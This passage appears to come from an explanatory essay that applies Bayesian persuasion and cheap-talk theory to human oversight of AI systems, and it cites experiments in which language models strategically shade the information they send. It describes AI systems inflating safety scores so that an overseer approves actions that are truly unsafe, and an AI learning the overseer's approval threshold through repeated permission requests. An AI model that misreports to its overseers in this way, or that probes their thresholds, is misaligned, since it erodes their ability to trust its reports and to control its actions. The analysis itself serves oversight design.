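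Cheng and You see these results as broadly in line with Bayesian persuasion, but the receivers' errors may explain much of the effect. Suppose a rational receiver always chose the point on the scale nearest to her average belief. Because information can't change that belief on average, the sender could gain only from the rounding, which is worth at most one point. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded this limit with Llama over three rounds, and it moved Mistral-7B by 1.48 points with a single message. Other ways of choosing a point would allow larger gains, and 45 people who reviewed transcripts with the Llama receiver found its changes of opinion broadly reasonable. Still, how far a receiver moved depended heavily on the model.

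Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight language models as senders in 39,569 trials of Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk game. The receiver wants her action to match the state, a number between 0 and 1, while the sender wants her action to exceed the state by a fixed amount, the bias. At a bias of 0.12, the most informative equilibrium reveals only which of two intervals contains the state. The models revealed about 4.5 times as much information as that equilibrium, typically by stating the true number plus the bias.

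A receiver who knows how the sender inflates its scores can subtract the bias and recover the true score, but one who takes the reported score at face value does what the sender wants. For example, an overseer who approves any action with a reported safety score of 0.9 would approve actions with a true score of 0.78.

The models that use step-by-step reasoning seemed able to follow the equilibrium. When told how many intervals the equilibrium has, they stated a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of messages, while the other models almost never did. But following the equilibrium would have lowered their payoff, because the simulated receiver had already adjusted to their messages, so the experiment doesn't show how they would behave if being vague raised their payoff.

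*Information Bargaining* (2025) first tested five language models on 62 persuasion problems with known solutions. Only two, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, matched the theory closely enough to be used in the rest of the study. Some simulations also build rationality into the receiver. One receiver in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) was prompted to use Bayes' rule and always maximise its expected payoff. If such a receiver behaves as the theory predicts, that is only weak evidence of how the model would treat a report in ordinary use.

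### How well the model fits

The theory assumes that the sender has stable preferences. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), researchers asked seven language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a ranking to each model's answers. The rankings predicted 94 percent of further choices on average, but the study also reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that models make coherent economic choices, but distinguishes this from making choices that irrelevant details can't affect. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such results vary with the prompt and the model version, and don't establish that a model has a stable utility function.

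Bergemann and colleagues reply that "AI preferences" can be shorthand for coherent behaviour, and they expect commercial pressure to make future systems more coherent. For now, it seems safer to treat "the system always wants approval" as a pessimistic assumption than as a description of current systems.

The overseer may also not know what the system wants. Suppose she thinks it is either honest or always seeks approval, and that which of these is true is independent of whether the action is safe. The calculation is then the same as for credibility, so she should believe a clean report if she thinks the system has at least a 0.56 probability of being honest.

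The overseer can benefit if the system doesn't know her threshold. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models an AI and a human who both have private information and interact repeatedly. The AI sees the human's choice only when it asks for permission, so each request can reveal something about her preferences. An overseer who answers thousands of requests probably can't keep her threshold secret for long.

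A common prior is a strong assumption, and Bergemann and colleagues relax it by allowing the designer and the agent to disagree about how likely each state is. Suppose an overseer believes that 80 percent of actions are safe and is willing to accept at most 10 percent unsafe actions among those she approves. If a new kind of task has lowered the true share of safe actions to 60 percent, a reporting rule that just met her limit before will mislead her, and about 23 percent of the actions she approves will be unsafe.

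Repeated interaction can help the overseer. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) points out that she can reward or discipline an agent's current behaviour through what she authorises it to do later. This works only if the agent's behaviour responds to those later permissions. If a company replaces its model every few months, the company's reputation may be a better source of discipline than the model's.

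The theory can mislead an overseer who applies it too literally. Its predictions that unchecked claims are worthless and that silence implies unfavorable information depend on a sender who chooses the message that serves it best. The language models in the cheap-talk experiment revealed far more than equilibrium allows, so an overseer who ignored all their reports would have lost useful information.

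The upper limit on approvals, by contrast, applies equally to a scheming system, an honest one and one that makes random errors. Suppose an overseer with a threshold of 0.9 approves 97 percent of requests. Unless at least 87 percent of all requests are safe, she is approving requests that she would block if she interpreted the reports correctly.
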